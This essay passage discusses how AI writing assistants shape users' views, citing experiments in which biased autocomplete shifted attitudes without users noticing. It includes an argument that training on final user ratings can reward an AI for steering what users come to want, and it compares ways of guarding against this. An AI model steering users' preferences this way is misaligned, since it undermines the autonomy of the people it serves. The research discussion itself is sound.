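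In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how this happens. They interviewed 19 people who had just written a post with a similar assistant, playing back a recording of the session. Suggestions tended to appear before people had finished their own thought, so people stopped thinking of ideas and started judging the assistant's. They often accepted anything they didn't disagree with. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, harassment and mental health, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". People still felt in control, since they could always delete the text.

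Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When the assistant brought up a topic, people were more likely to write about it, even in sentences they wrote themselves. But the assistant was continuing what people had typed, so it probably picked up some topics from them.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments that repeated the test with 2,582 people in all. The participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice the bias. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the work when it appeared in a journal in March 2026. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift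 societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Helping someone write may therefore influence her more than arguing with her.

In all these experiments, researchers instructed the assistant to take a side. An ordinary assistant without such instructions would probably push less consistently in one direction. But when it writes a speech, it still has to choose the ending that the user will read.

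### One speech in three drafts

Suppose the daughter gets three drafts of her speech from an AI.

The first spends a page praising her father. She cuts the page at once because he hates compliments in public. She hadn't told the AI this, but she would have said so a month ago if asked. She has discovered that one of her existing preferences matters here.

The second draft leaves out the year the firm nearly went under, and she hasn't decided whether to mention it. She thinks about which guests would be proud and which embarrassed, phones one of her father's old colleagues, and decides to include two sentences thanking the people who stayed. She had no preference before, but she has now formed one and can explain why.

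The third draft has a new ending, in which her father gave his best years to the firm and now finally belongs to his family. She has never thought of his career that way. But the ending is moving and nothing in it is clearly false, so she keeps it, and by the night of the party she believes it. The AI has given her this preference, since she would have been just as happy to keep an ending about what he taught her about work.

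| Part of the speech | Did she already have a view? | What her decision depended on |
|---|---|---|
| A page of praise | Yes | Her father's dislike of compliments |
| The firm's bad year | No | The guests, and what his colleague told her |
| The ending | No | Which ending the AI happened to write |

The AI sees only that she cut a page, added two sentences and kept an ending. If it uses the error model from the photo example, it treats all three as evidence of a goal she had from the start. It may then more confidently write a similar ending for her mother's retirement.

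The line between forming a preference and being given one isn't sharp. The colleague influenced her too, and she might still endorse the ending after a week's thought. A useful test is whether she would have reached the same view if the AI had shown her something else. Nobody can run that test on one person, but researchers can run it on a group. Suppose they randomly show one ending to half the users and another to the rest, and 80 percent of each half keep the ending they see. About 20 percent of all users would then reject the first ending and about 20 percent the second, so at least about 60 percent would keep whichever one they were shown. By similar reasoning, the ten-point difference in the 2023 survey means that the assistant changed the answers of at least roughly one person in ten.

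### Measuring, deliberating or following a role

One position is that the AI should measure what the daughter already wants as accurately as it can, and otherwise avoid influencing her thinking. This works well for the page of praise. Its supporters can also cite the markets in which preference reversals disappeared as evidence that careful enough conditions may reveal an underlying stable preference.

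But people in those markets may instead have learned to be consistent because they were penalised for inconsistency, and the daughter won't give enough retirement speeches to learn that way. If she has no view about the ending, there is nothing to measure. With the road safety programmes, better versions of the two methods would probably just confirm that they give different answers. Slovic is careful not to assume that people's choices show their true preferences and that their prices are mistaken.

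Another position is that the AI should help her think and then act on the view she reaches. Slovic quotes researchers who wanted the designers of surveys about environmental values to work as architects, who help people build a view they can defend, and "not as archaeologists". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a version in which the AI serves what a person would want if she were better informed or had thought longer. That would help the baker, who would turn down the adjustment clause if she understood it. They consider this approach only a partial solution, because people also change in ways that don't make them better informed. For example, if the daughter comes to prefer solemn speeches as she gets older, neither her old preference nor her new one is a mistake.

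The more serious problem is that an AI that knows more than the user can steer what she comes to want. Suppose it knows 20 relevant facts about price clauses, and the baker has time for four. Of the 4,845 possible selections, some would lead her to accept the adjustment clause and others to refuse it. Even if all four facts are true and she thinks carefully about them, she can't know what the other 16 were. MacLean, a philosopher whom Slovic discusses, saw the same difficulty for doctors. If patients construct their preferences while the doctor explains the options, the doctor helps construct them and has to do so without dominating the patient. MacLean offered no simple rules for how to do that.

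An AI can learn to steer people without having bad intentions. Suppose the daughter hasn't decided whether she wants a solemn speech or a funny one. She would rate the AI's speech 9 out of 10 if she settled on solemn, but 6 if she settled on funny. If developers train the AI on its users' final ratings, conversations that lead people like her to want a solemn speech earn three more points, so training encourages those conversations.

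Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a third position, in which the AI follows the standards of its role. They say a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It respects the values behind her requests and lets them change without manipulating them. It also respects other people. The AI still has to learn what she prefers, but her preferences alone don't determine how it should help her. They argue that developers already do something like this, because the raters in RLHF mostly judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

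This position gives the best guidance about the ending. A good assistant would tell the daughter that the speech could end in several quite different ways. But the rule against manipulation requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious where to draw that line, and they leave the standards for society to decide. Enforcing the standards would also be difficult. If developers had asked the writers in the 2023 experiment whether their assistant was fair, most would have approved an assistant that had been instructed to take a side. Even among the writers who disagreed with the assistant, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

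Each position suits one part of the daughter's speech, so an AI could reasonably use all three. It would have to recognise which parts she already has a view about, and it can't tell this from her edits alone.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to warn people that the assistant is biased. Digital Watch reports that in the one test described here, a warning didn't prevent people's attitudes from shifting, whether it came before or after they wrote.

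*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people rely less on an AI when someone presents it as having values. That might make them more careful, but the AI could still influence them, as it did in the 2023 experiment, where people wrote most of the sentences themselves.

More time may make people somewhat harder to sway. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant shifted the opinions in people's posts by 0.38 when they finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. However, people chose their own pace, so the slower writers may already have had firmer views.

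Letting people think before they see any AI output is a more promising change. The interviews in *Reactive Writers* suggest that much of the influence comes from suggestions that arrive within a second or two of a pause. The daughter could first write down a few points about her father, and the AI could then build the speech around them. Two of the developers who wrote tests marked outputs before choosing criteria. They found this very useful, but they were still reacting to a model's work.

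An AI could also show varied options before it recommends one. If she hasn't settled five yes-or-no choices, there are 32 possible speeches, but two drafts that differ on all five would show her both sides of every choice. She could then pick the parts she prefers from each draft. This works only if the AI knows which choices are open. The options it leaves out can also steer her as much as the ones it includes. None of the studies above tested whether varied options reduce a model's influence.

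Asking the same question in two ways could at least show where she has no settled view. The AI might ask which ending she prefers, and later ask how sorry she would be to lose each. If the answers conflict, it should treat the question as open rather than average them. This approach follows from the casino experiment. It would double the number of questions, so it makes sense only for choices that matter.

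An AI can also show the daughter what it has concluded from her edits. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes a tool for programming teachers who check a model's feedback to students. The teachers had hesitated to apply a criterion widely because they couldn't tell whether it would work in other cases, so the tool shows which conditions each piece of feedback meets. If the AI has concluded that the daughter wants no praise, it could show her that this rule would also remove the thanks from her father's oldest colleague.

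Users may not like safeguards that slow them down. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies a related problem, that AI help changes how readers see a writer and her opinions. It also examines whether developers can reduce these distortions without making people like the assistant less. The daughter might well prefer an AI that gives her one moving speech to one that asks her to choose between two endings.

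Researchers could compare these safeguards by randomly giving people one finished draft, two contrasting drafts, or a few minutes to make notes first. Within each group, they would vary which ending the AI favours. The best safeguard is the one that makes people's final choice depend least on the ending the AI favours, provided they still agree with their choice a week later.
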